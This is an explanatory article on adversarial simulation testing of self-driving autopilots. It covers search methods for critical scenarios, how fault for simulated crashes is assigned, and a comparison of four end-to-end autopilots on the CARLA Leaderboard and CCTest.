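The published tests cover merging, changing lanes, crossing at a yield sign and crossing at traffic lights, with at most three other vehicles. Li and colleagues argue that a long drive is a series of such conflicts and that only the nearest vehicles matter in each. That describes how a driver ought to decide, but a neural network may respond to anything in the camera image, so tests at a few simple junctions won't reveal faults such as braking for shadows. None of the four neural-network autopilots they tested went faster than 6.5 m/s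 (23 km/h), and Li and colleagues warn that some defects may appear only at higher speeds. Finally, unless the autopilot decides consistently, passing a test at the boundary doesn't show that it would pass easier ones.

### Letting a computer search

A search can find critical tests without anyone working out the boundary in advance. An optimiser changes what the other road users do, runs the simulation, and uses a surrogate measure, such as the shortest time to collision, to choose the next attempt. Most early attempts end without a collision, so collisions alone would give the optimiser little information. The surrogate measure can show whether a change brought the vehicles closer to a crash.

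*SafePlanner* is a genetic search, which repeatedly makes random changes to a group of scenarios and keeps the best. Kim and colleagues run it as follows:

1. Take a starting scenario, which consists of a route for Apollo and a behaviour for one other vehicle. Fill the group with copies of it.
2. Change the other vehicle in each copy at random. It gets a new position near the ego vehicle, a new manoeuvre and a starting speed between 0 and 40 km/h.
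3. Run every scenario in the simulator with Apollo driving.
4. Give each run the score w₀d + w₁l + w₂θ. Here d is the average distance between the two vehicles, l is the ego vehicle's average distance from the centre of its lane, and θ is its average angle to the lane.
5. Record the scenario as hazardous if the ego vehicle hits something, stands still for too long or fails its task, such as reaching the destination or making an emergency stop.
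6. Select the scenarios with the best scores as the next group and return to step 2. After a set number of rounds, move on to the next starting scenario.

Kim and colleagues chose the weights by experiment. To steer the search towards danger, w₀ must have the opposite sign to the other two weights, because danger increases as distance shrinks and as deviation from the lane grows. They made 20,635 runs from 712 starting scenarios, and 520 of the runs (about one in forty) were hazardous. They sorted the hazardous runs by hand and traced them to 15 causes.

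The checks in step 5 heavily affect what a search finds. At least 407 of the 520 hazardous runs involved no collision, so a search that checked only for crashes would have missed them. In these runs, the car got stuck or failed to complete its task. In one group, Apollo did not change lanes because it measured the lane centres as 3.88 metres apart, above its limit of 3.80 metres.

The score that guides the search matters just as much, and using an average can make the search favour less dangerous tests. Suppose another car stays 20 metres away for 29 seconds and passes half a metre away for one second. Its average distance is 19.4 metres, so a car that follows steadily at 15 metres would count as closer, though nothing dangerous happened.

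This search also required detailed knowledge of Apollo. Kim and colleagues extracted from its code 80 possible transitions between driving situations, such as from following a lane to turning at lights, and tested 30 of them. They left out yield signs and parking, among other things, because the simulator's maps lacked the necessary markings. Each test had only one other vehicle, travelling in the same direction as Apollo, so the search could not find failures that need an oncoming car, a pedestrian or two other vehicles acting together. Its runs exercised 84% of the functions and 63% of the decisions in Apollo's planning software.

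### Other ways to search

Genetic search works best when a few numbers describe a test case. The alternatives can control the other vehicles in more detail, but they have their own requirements.

| Method | What it adjusts | How it makes a case more dangerous | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic search | A few starting values | Changes or combines the best cases so far | Many runs of the tested system |
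| Reinforcement learning | Another vehicle's decisions over time | Rewards decisions that lead to danger | Many training runs |
| Gradient methods | The points of a path | Moves each point in the direction that improves a formula | A formula with usable gradients |
| Guided diffusion | A path that a traffic model is generating | Nudges the path as it takes shape | A model trained on recorded driving |

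Many genetic searches also combine two dangerous cases, for example by taking the starting distance from one and the speed from the other. The result may not be dangerous. If one van was a threat because it was close and another because it was fast, the combination may be neither close nor fast.

If another vehicle chooses its acceleration and steering ten times a second, a five-second scenario has 100 values to set. For problems this large, researchers often use reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error which actions bring the ego vehicle closer to a crash. The trained network can react to the ego vehicle's actions. Li and colleagues consider designing an opponent that creates danger but always leaves the ego vehicle a way to avoid a crash about as hard as designing a safe autopilot. They also stress that neither genetic search nor reinforcement learning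 is certain to find the worst case. If a search finds no failure, the system may be safe or the search may have missed one.

Liu and colleagues have a language model write the main threat, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked truck, and then use gradients to make the scene harder. The language model can draw on 27 traffic regulations, 100 driving-test questions and 14 types of pre-crash situation. Its description becomes a script for the CARLA simulator, to which Liu and colleagues add ten background vehicles. They calculate which four of these have the paths that matter most to the ego vehicle and the pedestrian. An optimiser then shifts part of each of the four paths in small steps to bring the vehicle closer to the ego vehicle, keep its motion smooth, and move it onto the line of sight between the ego vehicle and the pedestrian, where it can hide the pedestrian.

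The optimiser needs only the vehicles' paths, so it works without access to the driving software. But in the final test, the four vehicles follow their new paths whatever the ego vehicle does. If it slows down early, they may block a stretch of road it hasn't reached yet. Three driving agents crashed in an average of 82% of the resulting scenarios, though this rate doesn't measure how many crashes were avoidable.

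A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into realistic traffic by removing the noise in steps. Pal, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles*, trained one on a million recorded driving scenes and used it to control a single opponent. During the later steps, they nudge the opponent's path towards a chosen manoeuvre. For braking, they set a target speed v* and penalise any distance the opponent travels beyond what that speed allows:

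E = average over time steps k of max(s(k) − k·v*·Δt, 0)²

Here s(k) is the distance travelled after k steps of length Δt. If the target speed is 5 m/s, the opponent should have covered 10 metres after two seconds. A path that has reached 14 metres by then incurs a penalty of 16, and the gradient of E shortens it. For a cut-in, the penalty is the opponent's squared distance from the centre of the ego vehicle's lane. Pal and colleagues can also apply the two penalties in sequence, so that a vehicle too far ahead to affect the ego vehicle first brakes and then cuts in.

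For junctions, one method uses a formula based on time to collision. It aims the opponent at where the ego vehicle will be a little later, because aiming at the ego vehicle's current position tended to cause abrupt crashes that the planner had no chance to avoid.

The opponent replans as the ego vehicle reacts, and the planner being tested can be a black box. But a person has to write a formula for each manoeuvre and find scenes where the manoeuvre makes sense. Pal and colleagues picked 25 scenes by hand from 1,118, and they acknowledge this may have biased the selection.

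### From a description to a formal scenario

A diffusion model keeps traffic realistic, but this makes unusual behaviour harder to produce. In *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first tried nudging vehicles while the model was removing noise, but the next step pulled them back towards normal driving. They instead let the model finish, then edit its output to obey a set of formal rules.

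They write the rules in signal temporal logic, a notation for statements about quantities that change over time. A rule for sudden braking reads

F[0.8, 2] G[0, 1] (acceleration < −3.5 m/s²)

F means "at some moment in this interval" and G means "throughout this interval", so the rule requires the vehicle in front to start braking between 0.8 and 2 seconds into the scene and to brake harder than 3.5 metres per second squared for a full second.

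A solver can work with such a rule because it gives a margin as well as a yes or no. If the lowest braking value during that second is 4.0, the vehicle satisfies the rule by 0.5. If it is 3.0, the vehicle misses by 0.5, and the solver can calculate which change to the vehicle's path would help. When rules are combined, the overall margin is the smallest of their margins if they are joined by "and", or the largest if they are joined by "or".

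To produce a braking scenario, the method goes through these steps:

1. A language model receives a description in ordinary English and drafts the rules. Each rule names the one vehicle that the solver may move to satisfy it and any others that it merely refers to.
2. A checking program looks for errors, such as a rule that lets the ego vehicle react before the attack is visible. The language model gets up to three rounds to correct them.
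3. The solver takes a five-second traffic scene and changes the path of the vehicle in front as little as possible. It must brake so that the ego vehicle would hit it by driving on as before.
4. The solver finds the moment at which the braking becomes visible, defined as more than 2 metres per second squared for 0.4 seconds. It holds the ego vehicle to its original path for another 0.6 seconds, the reaction time, and then looks for the smallest change that avoids a collision.
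5. A monitor checks the finished scene against the exact rules and accepts or rejects it.

Zeng and colleagues tested the effect of letting each rule move only one vehicle. In 400 attempts at cut-ins and sudden braking, the full method, which has this restriction, produced a valid scenario 71% of the time. When every rule could move both vehicles, the rate fell to 1%, because the easiest way for the solver to protect the ego vehicle was to move the attacker out of its way. A hand-written formula, with weights tuned separately for each type of scenario, had a rate of 57%.

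The order in which the solver handles the vehicles also matters. When it solved for both at once, the attacker followed the ego vehicle's evasive manoeuvre. In 41% of the cut-in attempts, the attacker cut in so sharply that the two would have collided if the ego vehicle had not reacted, although the rules required only an unsafe gap. When the solver handled the attack first, this happened in at most 1% of attempts.

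The language model's part is less reliable. Six models drafted rules from descriptions of NHTSA crash types, and 152 of 698 attempts led to valid scenarios, compared with 100 when the same models wrote optimisation code instead. However, in the comparison Zeng and colleagues had planned in advance, the advantage of writing rules was only four percentage points and could have been due to chance. Many failures came from rules that the solver could not satisfy, such as one that confined a turning car to the ego vehicle's road.

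In a separate experiment, the method produced at least one valid scenario for 11 of the 16 crash types that the public driving data could represent. Those 11 types account for 47% of US crashes. For four of them, the method produced only one valid scenario.

The scenarios may also be milder than the term "safety-critical" suggests. Under the standard braking rules, the ego vehicle could usually avoid a collision by slowing at 0.5 metres per second squared, because the solver makes the smallest change that satisfies the rules. Zeng and colleagues added a rule for how hard the ego vehicle should have to brake. At its strictest setting, the typical braking needed rose to 2.0 metres per second squared, but valid scenarios fell from 73 to 64 per 100 attempts.

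One run of the solver takes about three minutes on a single processor thread. On a graphics card, it can process about 650 scenes an hour in batches. The solver doesn't use the planner being tested, so testers can give every planner the same scenarios. But this also means the attacks don't target a particular planner's weaknesses. Zeng and colleagues leave adapting the attacks to each planner for future work. Their data had no traffic-light states or reversing vehicles, and every scenario in their main experiments had a single attacker. Because the method generates only paths, it can't by itself show that a car fails to detect the vehicle in front.

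## When a car fails an adversarial test, is the car at fault?

A tester can easily build a simulated crash that no driving system could avoid, for example by placing another car close behind the ego vehicle, setting it to twice the ego vehicle's speed and never letting it brake. The main objection to adversarial testing is that many reported failures are like this, so testers learn nothing from them about the system under test. Researchers who reviewed the crashes found that the objection is often right, though how often depends on the test method and on how they defined fault.

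### Who caused the crashes?

In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li and colleagues gather counts from five studies:

| Test method | What controls the other vehicles | Accidents | Not the ego vehicle's fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random baseline | Constant speed, no reactions | 1,109 | 1,109 (100%) |
| AV-Fuzzer | Genetic search | 192 | 151 (79%) |
| DriveFuzz | Search over set paths | 31 | 10 (32%) |
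| Four reinforcement-learning methods | Trained attacker | 256 to 290 each | 5.9% to 36.7% |
| CARLA Leaderboard | Random traffic and staged incidents | 104 | 25 (24%) |

In *Doppelgänger Test Generation for Revealing Bugs in Autonomous Driving Software*, Huai, Chen and colleagues compared their method with a deliberately crude baseline, in which they programmed vehicles to ignore both the traffic rules and everybody else. In 240 hours, these vehicles had 1,109 collisions with Apollo, and Huai and colleagues blamed Apollo for none of them. In 1,097 cases, another vehicle hit the Apollo car from behind while the Apollo car was waiting at a stop line or driving normally. Huai and colleagues consider this baseline about as capable as earlier search tools, but the counts for AV-Fuzzer and DriveFuzz suggest that real tools do better.

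*DiaVio* (Lu, Tian and colleagues, 2024) sorted the 192 AV-Fuzzer crashes by hand and, according to Li and colleagues, found that other vehicles caused 151 of them. The DriveFuzz count of 31 crashes comes from a 2024 paper that introduced another search tool, TM-Fuzzer. Lu and colleagues got 19 when they ran DriveFuzz themselves. Such differences are normal. *Empirical Evaluation of Simulation-based Fuzz Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Yang, Zhou and Chen) found that the choice of starting scenarios alone can change how many violations a tool finds. It also compared the oracles of seven tools, all of which count a collision, meaning any contact between the ego vehicle and something else, as a failure.

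The reinforcement-learning figures are from Yang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *AuthSim*. They trained attackers with four different rewards and ran 1,000 scenarios with each on a simulated three-lane motorway. Three of the rewards used standard surrogate safety measures. With the worst of these, 94 of the 256 crashes were not the ego vehicle's fault. With the fourth reward, which they designed to avoid such crashes, the figure was 17 of 287. They assigned fault based only on which vehicle drove into which.

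The last count is from Li and colleagues' study of the CARLA Leaderboard, so the problem affects ordinary benchmarks too. All five studies introduced or promoted a new method, which gave the researchers a reason to look for flaws in existing methods. The studies also did not share a definition of fault, so the percentages are only roughly comparable.

Two members of Lu's team spent three days sorting 211 crashes by hand. The team then trained a language model on American accident reports, and it sorted the same crashes in two hours. Its liability verdicts matched the human ones in 93.84% of cases, or all but 13. In those 13, the ego vehicle was either held liable for someone else's mistake or cleared of its own.

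### Blame and avoidability

Whether a driver was to blame and whether the driver could have avoided the crash are different questions:

| | A careful driver would have avoided the crash | No driver could have avoided it |
|---|---|---|
| **The ego vehicle broke a rule** | It pulls out in front of a van with right of way. | The test starts it at 50 km/h, 5 metres before a yield sign, as a van crosses. |
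| **Another road user broke a rule** | A car approaches a stop sign in plain view without slowing down. | A truck pulls out 8 metres ahead of the ego vehicle, which is doing 50 km/h. |

Most of the counts above concern blame. To improve the software, an engineer needs to know whether it could have avoided the crash.

In one of the crashes in the random baseline, Apollo stopped at a stop sign, found the junction clear and moved off. Another vehicle was approaching its own stop sign at 10 m/s, and Apollo predicted that it would stop. When it didn't slow down, Apollo predicted that it would go straight on, but it turned and hit the car Apollo was driving. Huai and colleagues put the whole blame on the other vehicle because it had ignored the sign. But a cautious driver who noticed its speed might have waited, since a car still doing 10 m/s 10 metres from the line would have to brake hard, at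 5 metres per second squared, to stop there.

### Giving the ego vehicle the lower priority

Li and colleagues recommend testing a car in situations where it has to give way. The other vehicles then only need to obey the traffic rules, and testers can set those vehicles' paths in advance without predicting what the tested car will do. If there is a collision, the tested car is at fault.

A car with lower priority can't always avoid a crash, as the car that starts 5 metres before a yield sign shows. Li and colleagues therefore combine priority with CCTest, which uses the car's measured braking and acceleration to ensure that a safe response exists.

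Such tests can still be hard to pass. When Li and colleagues tried 4,687 merging cases on four open-source autopilots in 2024, 781 ended in an accident. The accident rate was 0.8% for Apollo and 32% for the autopilot supplied with the LGSVL simulator. This approach tests only a car that joins a main road, not one that is already on the main road when another vehicle pulls out.

### Proving that a way out exists

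For more complicated traffic, testers can use a reference controller or a constraint solver to look for a safe path through each test case. Finding one shows that a crash was avoidable, at least in principle. If none is found, the case may be impossible, or the search may have missed a safe path. Li and colleagues point out that a tester who discards all such cases may lose the hardest tests that are still fair.

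A solver can also use the fact that the truck will pull out, which a driver couldn't know in advance, to slow the car before there is any sign of danger. Zeng and colleagues' scenario generator prevents this by including a reaction time. Without one, the proof shows only that a driver who already knew the truck would pull out would have been safe.

### Letting the software meet itself

Huai and colleagues' method, DoppelTest, uses a separate copy of Apollo to drive each vehicle. If two vehicles collide, at least one copy must have made a mistake, so Apollo has a fault whichever vehicle was to blame.

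One of the crashes happened even though no vehicle's goal was to cause one. A car driven by Apollo pulled out to pass a stationary car, then stopped on the centre line to let an oncoming car through. The oncoming car, also driven by Apollo, detected an obstacle in its lane and moved to go round it, but it too stopped on the centre line. The first car then calculated that the way was clear and returned to its lane. By then the car it had been passing was moving at 10 m/s, and the two collided.

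Huai and colleagues excluded 42 of the 125 collisions that DoppelTest found. In all 42, a pedestrian walked into a slow-moving car that had the right of way. The pedestrians followed set paths and did not react to traffic, so the argument about copies does not apply to them.

DoppelTest runs every car on a copy of Apollo, so it may miss failures that only a different driving style would provoke. It also gives each copy the exact positions of the others, so it can't find perception errors.

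### Asking what a careful driver would have done

A different approach is to replay the crash with a reference driver in place of the system under test. A United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping describes a "careful and competent" human driver, and researchers have turned this description into computer models. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (Xiao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses three such reference drivers to check its test generator, CARS. A crash counts against the driving system if the reference driver would have avoided it under the same attack.

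They applied the same check to three other generators, on city traffic from nuScenes:

| Generator | Crashes the main reference driver avoids | Time during which the attacker moves implausibly |
|---|---|---|
| STRIVE | 7.3% | 36.4% |
| Bezier-CAT | 21.1% | 73.1% |
| SafeSim | 44.8% | 12.9% |
| CARS | 88.7% | 0.04% |

The last column is a basic test of realism. It gives the share of time in which the attacker exceeds set limits on acceleration, braking, cornering or change in acceleration, such as 7 metres per second squared for acceleration and braking. An avoidable crash can still be unrealistic. In a simplified version of CARS, the reference driver avoided 45% of the crashes, but the attacker stayed within the limits throughout in only a quarter of these. So about 11% of all its crashes were both avoidable and physically plausible, compared with 86% for the full version.

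Earlier search tools had a more basic problem with realism. Huai and colleagues report that in the simulator these tools used, a vehicle told to speed up from 5 to 10 m/s did so instantly.

The verdict also depends on the reference driver. The other two references avoided 79.7% and 97.1% of the CARS crashes. All three avoided 73.8% and none avoided 2.2%, so for about a quarter of the crashes, whether the car should have coped depends on which careful driver it is compared with. When Xiao and colleagues used CARS on recorded traffic from German roundabouts, the main reference driver avoided only 57.5% of the crashes. This driver can only brake, which helps less when vehicles approach from the side.

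The replay can understate or overstate the car's fault. The main reference driver must follow the tested car's path and can change only its speed. If the car's mistake was to swerve into the attacker's lane, the reference driver swerves too, and the crash may look unavoidable. The attacker repeats its recorded movements during the replay, but in the original run it could adjust its attack as the car slowed down. The reference driver may therefore face an easier opponent than the car did.

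### Steering the search towards fair crashes

Filtering afterwards wastes effort if most crashes turn out to be unavoidable, so some researchers try to make the search itself favour avoidable ones. Xiao and colleagues describe CARS this way, but the reward they use to train the attacker has no term for responsibility. The attacker gains reward for approaching and hitting the car being tested, and loses some for the time taken. The replay with the reference driver happens later, so the high share of avoidable crashes seems to come largely from realistic movement and a good choice of attacker. CARS reassesses at every step which nearby vehicle poses the greatest threat, and it switches attackers in 12% to 16% of runs.

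AuthSim puts a form of fairness into the reward. It divides the road ahead of the ego vehicle into three zones. If another vehicle enters the nearest zone and keeps its speed, the ego vehicle cannot avoid hitting it, even by braking at once. In the middle zone, the ego vehicle can stop in time if it reacts quickly, and in the farthest zone gentle braking is enough. The reward favours attackers that enter the middle zone.

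Suppose the ego vehicle is 10 m/s faster than a car that cuts in. Yang and colleagues assume it brakes at 4 m/s², so it needs 10²/(2 × 4) = 12.5 metres to match the other car's speed. They also allow a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, during which the ego vehicle may still be accelerating at 2 m/s², which increases the distance to 17.1 metres. The middle zone between these distances is less than 5 metres long.

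AuthSim does well by its own test of fault. The ego vehicle drove into the other one in 94% of the crashes, compared with 63% to 77% for the other three rewards. In the crashes that began with a lane change, however, the attacker was on average only 7.2 metres away when it touched the lane marking, and the collision came 0.75 seconds later. If the gap closed steadily, the ego vehicle was about 9.6 m/s faster and needed 11.6 metres to avoid a crash by braking, even with no reaction time. A typical attack therefore began in the nearest zone, where braking could no longer prevent a crash, although steering might have. These crashes count as the ego vehicle's fault because it hit the other car from behind, but many of them look like false rejections.

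### Fifty-two accidents, four failures

Even if the car is at fault in every crash, a test may find fewer distinct problems than crashes. Li and colleagues report that 52 of 330 scenarios from DoppelTest ended in accidents, but only four of these were distinct. The other 48 repeated those four, differing only in road users that should not have affected the ego vehicle's decisions.

Huai and colleagues found something similar when they sorted violations by cause. The 123 violations for which they held Apollo responsible came from eight types of bug. Two types accounted for 74 of them. In 41, Apollo reacted too late when another road user changed direction, and in 33 it rolled slowly past a stop sign without stopping. Two other types appeared only twice each.

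A search produces duplicates because it is designed to return to whatever worked before. Once it has found a dangerous merge, small changes to that merge are the easiest way to find another crash. Developers therefore learn less from a tool that reports 52 crashes with four causes than from one that reports ten crashes with eight causes. They also learn little about the software from the share of failed tests, since it depends on how long the search spent on each weakness.

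Removing duplicates also requires judgement. Li and colleagues treat two cases as the same if they differ only in vehicles irrelevant to the driving decision. That is reasonable for Apollo when it receives exact positions, but less so for a neural network that responds to the whole camera image.

### When other road users break the rules

Li and colleagues limit their tests to traffic in which everyone else obeys the rules, so that a crash caused by another vehicle running a stop sign, for example, doesn't count as a failure of the autopilot. This is a sensible way to assign blame, but real drivers do run stop signs. A test without them cannot show whether a car anticipates such mistakes, or how well it limits the harm when a crash is certain.

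Suppose a truck pulls out 8 metres ahead of a car doing 50 km/h. If the car brakes immediately at 8 metres per second squared, it hits the truck at 29 km/h, having lost two thirds of its kinetic energy. If it takes half a second to react, it hits the truck at 48 km/h, having lost less than a tenth. That difference could decide whether the passengers survive. An oracle that checks only for collisions fails the car in both cases, and a tester who removes all unavoidable crashes discards both results. To learn from this case, the tester has to keep it and compare the impact speed with the lowest one possible.

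A self-driving car could avoid some of the crashes that rule-breakers cause. Huai and colleagues set all such crashes aside because developers have little control over vehicles that ignore the rules, but developers do control how far Apollo relies on other drivers to stop at a sign. Right of way also doesn't show which of the 42 pedestrians who walked into slow-moving cars a car could have avoided. A car can do little about somebody who walks into its side, but if the pedestrian steps out in front, a car moving at 2 m/s can stop within half a metre after it starts braking at 4 m/s².

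## What happened when four autopilots took both the CARLA Leaderboard and a critical-case test?

Li and colleagues tested four autopilots in the same simulator, using both version 1.0 of the CARLA Leaderboard and CCTest, their own method for building critical cases. LMDrive did badly on both tests. The tests ranked MILE and Transfuser in opposite orders, and each revealed serious faults that the other missed.

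All four are end-to-end systems, in which a neural network goes directly from sensor data to a path or to driving commands. Li and colleagues measured their top speeds on an empty motorway:

| Autopilot | Sensors | What the network produces | Top speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterFuser | Cameras and lidar | A path, whose speed a separate safety module can adjust | 5.0 m/s (18 km/h) |
| Transfuser | Cameras and lidar | A path | 4.0 m/s (14 km/h) |
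| MILE | Camera | Steering, acceleration and braking | 6.5 m/s (23 km/h) |
| LMDrive | Cameras and lidar | A path, using a large language model | 6.5 m/s (23 km/h) |

### Two tests in one simulator

For the Leaderboard, the autopilots drove four published sets of routes: Town05, Longest6, NEAT and LangAuto. Together, the sets contain 120 routes totaling about 120 km. The routes combine random traffic with staged incidents, but no set includes all ten types of incident. Only NEAT includes a car ahead that suddenly brakes, and none includes overtaking into an oncoming lane.

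CCTest consists of short runs in four situations: merging, changing lanes, crossing at a yield sign and crossing at traffic lights. In the first three, another car approaches with right of way, and a stationary vehicle blocks the road beyond the merge or crossing. Li and colleagues varied how far away the approaching car starts (the gap) and the length of free road before the stationary vehicle. The gap ranged from 0 to 40 metres, or up to 520 metres if the autopilot kept waiting, and the free road ranged from 0 to 520 metres. They ran each combination five times.

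As in DoppelTest, a copy of the autopilot being tested drove the approaching car, so any collision between the two cars showed a fault in that autopilot.

The oracle records whether the ego vehicle waited or went, and whether this was safe. Going is unsafe if, for example, both cars are in the junction at once, or if the ego vehicle enters on a red light. The oracle has separate verdicts for accidents (including which car drove into which), blocking the junction, and taking a wrong turn or leaving the road. It labels a car "over-cautious" if it waits despite having ample room.

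### Reading one set of results

MILE's results for merging from a standstill are easy to read because it did the same thing in all five runs of every case:

| Gap | Road blocked right at the merge | At least 40 m of free road |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 7.5 m | Waits | Waits |
| 10 m | Waits | Drives into the approaching car |
| 12.5 m or more | Waits | Merges safely |

Li and colleagues tried 13 lengths of free road from 40 to 520 metres, and the crash at 10 metres happened in all 65 runs. All of these crashes were avoidable, since MILE was standing still and could have stayed there.

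MILE does take other cars into account, because it waits for near ones and goes ahead of distant ones. It makes its mistake only within a range of gap sizes spanning less than 5 metres. When it approached the merge at 4 m/s, it made the mistake at a gap of 7.5 metres instead, and again crashed in all 65 runs with free road ahead. According to CCTest's calculation, a gap of 6.7 metres was already enough for a safe merge at that speed, so at 7.5 metres MILE could safely have either waited or gone.

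Random traffic would seldom expose this fault. Suppose that whenever MILE reaches a merge, the nearest approaching car is equally likely to be at any distance up to 40 metres. The car would then be within the band in fewer than one merge in eight, and the fault would never appear when the road was empty. Across all the Leaderboard routes, MILE caused one accident while merging.

InterFuser was less predictable near the point where it switched from waiting to going. With a gap of 11.3 metres and 400 metres of free road, five identical runs had four different outcomes, so a single run could have shown any of them. InterFuser waited safely, merged safely, drove into the other car, or pulled out and the other car hit it.

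### Lane changes and yield signs

Only InterFuser changed lanes, and it had 119 accidents in 730 runs (16.3%). Most happened at a gap of 15 metres, below its calculated minimum of 19.2 metres. None happened at 30 metres or more.

The other three stayed in their lane however much room they had. Li and colleagues ran additional tests to find out why. MILE and LMDrive could not pass a stationary vehicle whether it was 10 or 100 metres ahead, and they could not change lanes even on an empty road. Transfuser could pass the vehicle, but only if it was at least 45 metres ahead. In CCTest it was 1.9 metres ahead, and Li and colleagues accept that this explains Transfuser's caution. The "over-cautious" verdicts on Transfuser therefore look more like false rejections, while those on MILE and LMDrive reflect a basic inability to change lanes.

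At the yield sign, all four autopilots failed more often than they succeeded. InterFuser, MILE and Transfuser never waited safely for the approaching car. They drove into the junction, which was safe only when the gap was at least about 25 to 35 metres, depending on the autopilot and its starting speed. LMDrive usually turned right instead of going straight on, and sometimes ended up on the pavement. Only seven of its 300 test cases had at least one run in which it crossed safely.

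Most of the first three autopilots' failures were not collisions. When InterFuser started from rest, it collided only at gaps of 0 and 2.5 metres. At gaps of 5 to 20 metres, both cars were usually in the junction together but did not touch. An oracle that checked only for collisions would have passed nearly all of these runs. The rule against sharing the junction is strict, since the zone is 20 metres long and a human driver might start to cross before the other car has left it. But a car that never gives way at a yield sign has a serious fault, however strict the rule is for individual runs.

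### How the Leaderboard ranked the same autopilots

InterFuser had the highest score on all four sets of routes. Transfuser came second, 3 to 5 points behind on three sets and 8.5 points behind on Town05. MILE was third on three sets, more than 10 points behind Transfuser, and scored only 10 out of 100 on Town05. LMDrive's best score was 41, on NEAT.

In CCTest, InterFuser and MILE did better overall than Transfuser and LMDrive. But MILE's advantage over Transfuser is doubtful because it comes partly from the traffic-light test, which MILE passed by ignoring the lights.

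Transfuser's second place on the Leaderboard is also doubtful. In normal traffic, it caused more accidents than any other autopilot. On the Longest6 routes, it caused 15 accidents while following another vehicle, while none of the others caused more than three.

The Leaderboard's scoring formula helps explain why Transfuser still ranked so high. Each collision with a vehicle multiplies the score for that route by 0.60. Longest6 has 36 routes, so even if each of the 15 accidents happened on a different route, they would lower an otherwise perfect average by only 17 points. MILE hit pedestrians in 55 of 116 staged crossings on the same routes, or about 1.5 times per route, and each hit halves the route's score.

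### How many of the Leaderboard accidents were avoidable?

Li and colleagues counted 104 accidents in normal traffic. The tested autopilots caused 79 of them, and background vehicles driven by CARLA's own autopilot caused the other 25. Li and colleagues assume that the ego vehicle could have handled every normal case safely, because all the vehicles start from rest. On that assumption, the autopilots could have avoided at least the 79 accidents they caused.

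The staged incidents with rule-breaking road users or abnormal traffic signals led to more than 170 further accidents, most of them involving MILE. Nobody worked out how many were avoidable. Li and colleagues point out that the pedestrians and cyclists move at a constant speed and can run into the side of a passing car, which the driver can do little about.

The other autopilots' results suggest that MILE could have avoided many of its collisions with pedestrians. In the same 116 crossings on Longest6, InterFuser hit four pedestrians, Transfuser two and LMDrive none. InterFuser and Transfuser drive more slowly than MILE, which makes it easier to stop, but LMDrive has the same top speed as MILE. However, LMDrive left its planned route on more than half of the drives, so it may have met the pedestrians under different conditions. Comparing several autopilots in the same incident doesn't prove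 that a particular crash was avoidable, but the Leaderboard could easily add this check.

The autopilots had fewer than ten accidents across all the routes in staged incidents that leave a safe way out. This is partly because the routes contain few such incidents. The incidents also use fixed speeds and distances, which may not be difficult for the car being tested.

### The red lights that CCTest missed

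InterFuser passed 140 of its 150 CCTest runs at traffic lights, and MILE passed 115. When Li and colleagues then tested each of them at a red light, both drove straight through.

CCTest missed the fault because its traffic-light cases rarely required InterFuser or MILE to stop. The light turns yellow just as the run begins, and the test varies only the ego vehicle's starting speed and the free road beyond the junction. The two autopilots nearly always had enough time to cross, so one that cannot tell red from green would do equally well. The yield-sign cases included gaps that were too short as well as gaps that were long enough, so they exposed cars that always go.

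Transfuser passed for the opposite reason, because it waited in every run. Waiting was correct, since its top speed is too low to cross the 20-metre junction in the five seconds available. But a car that never moved would also have passed. A few runs with an ordinary red light and an ordinary green one would have distinguished a car that obeys the signal from one that always goes or always waits.

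The Leaderboard routes have many such lights, and the autopilots handled them very differently. MILE ran up to 1.71 red lights per kilometre, on Town05, and LMDrive up to 2.89, on NEAT. Most of these lights had been red for some time when the car drove through. Transfuser ran at most 0.21 per kilometre, so its caution in CCTest was probably not due only to an inability to move fast enough.

InterFuser ran between 0.11 and 0.69 red lights per kilometre. Li and colleagues suggest that its good results in CCTest came from a policy of ignoring red lights. That doesn't quite fit its behaviour on the Leaderboard, where it often stopped for red lights in the middle of the road, well before the junction. It then missed several green phases and sometimes ran out of time. In CCTest, the ego vehicle starts at the edge of the junction, or less than 2 metres from it when moving at 4 m/s, so InterFuser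 may fail mainly when it is already close to the light. A tester would have to vary the starting distance to check this.

### What else each test found

Many other faults also appeared in only one of the two tests:

| Fault | CARLA Leaderboard | CCTest |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes while merging | MILE only | All four |
| Crashes where it should give way at a junction | MILE and Transfuser | All four |
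| Taking the wrong turn | Mainly LMDrive | LMDrive |
| Driving through red lights | All four, at very different rates | Found only in additional runs |
| Ignoring stop signs | Mainly MILE and Transfuser | Not tested |
| Hitting pedestrians and cyclists | Mainly MILE | Not tested |
| Leaving the lane on sharp bends | Mainly LMDrive | Not tested |
| Stopping far too early at red lights | InterFuser | Not tested |

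The first two rows are the strongest evidence for CCTest. In about 120 km of routes, InterFuser had no accident at a merge or at a junction where it had to give way. Its high score summarized those drives accurately, but anyone who took it to mean that InterFuser could judge a gap in traffic would have been wrong.

The lower half of the table is equally strong evidence against using CCTest alone. Transfuser ignored 1.54 stop signs per kilometre on Town05, and MILE ignored 0.73. Li and colleagues left stop signs out of CCTest because stopping at one needs only a simple control policy. Simple tasks still need testing, because end-to-end autopilots learn from examples and do not always learn easy tasks before hard ones. These four handled some difficult merges correctly while failing at tasks that any learner driver has to master.

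When both tests found the same fault, each gave different information about it. LMDrive left its planned route on more than half of the Leaderboard drives in every set, which shows that the problem is common. CCTest showed that it happens at the same junction across a wide range of distances, with or without a difficult gap. Together, these results make it unlikely that a few unusual maps or awkward encounters caused the problem.

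Blockages also had different causes in the two tests. On the Leaderboard, a car usually got stuck because it had just crashed and the wreck was in the way, or because the background vehicles had blocked each other. In CCTest, Transfuser and LMDrive blocked the junction when they could have proceeded safely. An engineer who tried to fix the Leaderboard blockages directly would mostly be working on a side effect of other faults.

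### Comparison with older, modular autopilots

In their 2024 study, Li and colleagues had used the same method on four modular autopilots: Apollo, Autoware, and the autopilots supplied with the CARLA and LGSVL simulators. A modular autopilot has separate components for jobs such as detecting objects, predicting their movements and planning a path. Engineers can inspect each component, but errors can arise when the components interact. Developers of end-to-end systems hope to avoid such errors by training the system as a whole.

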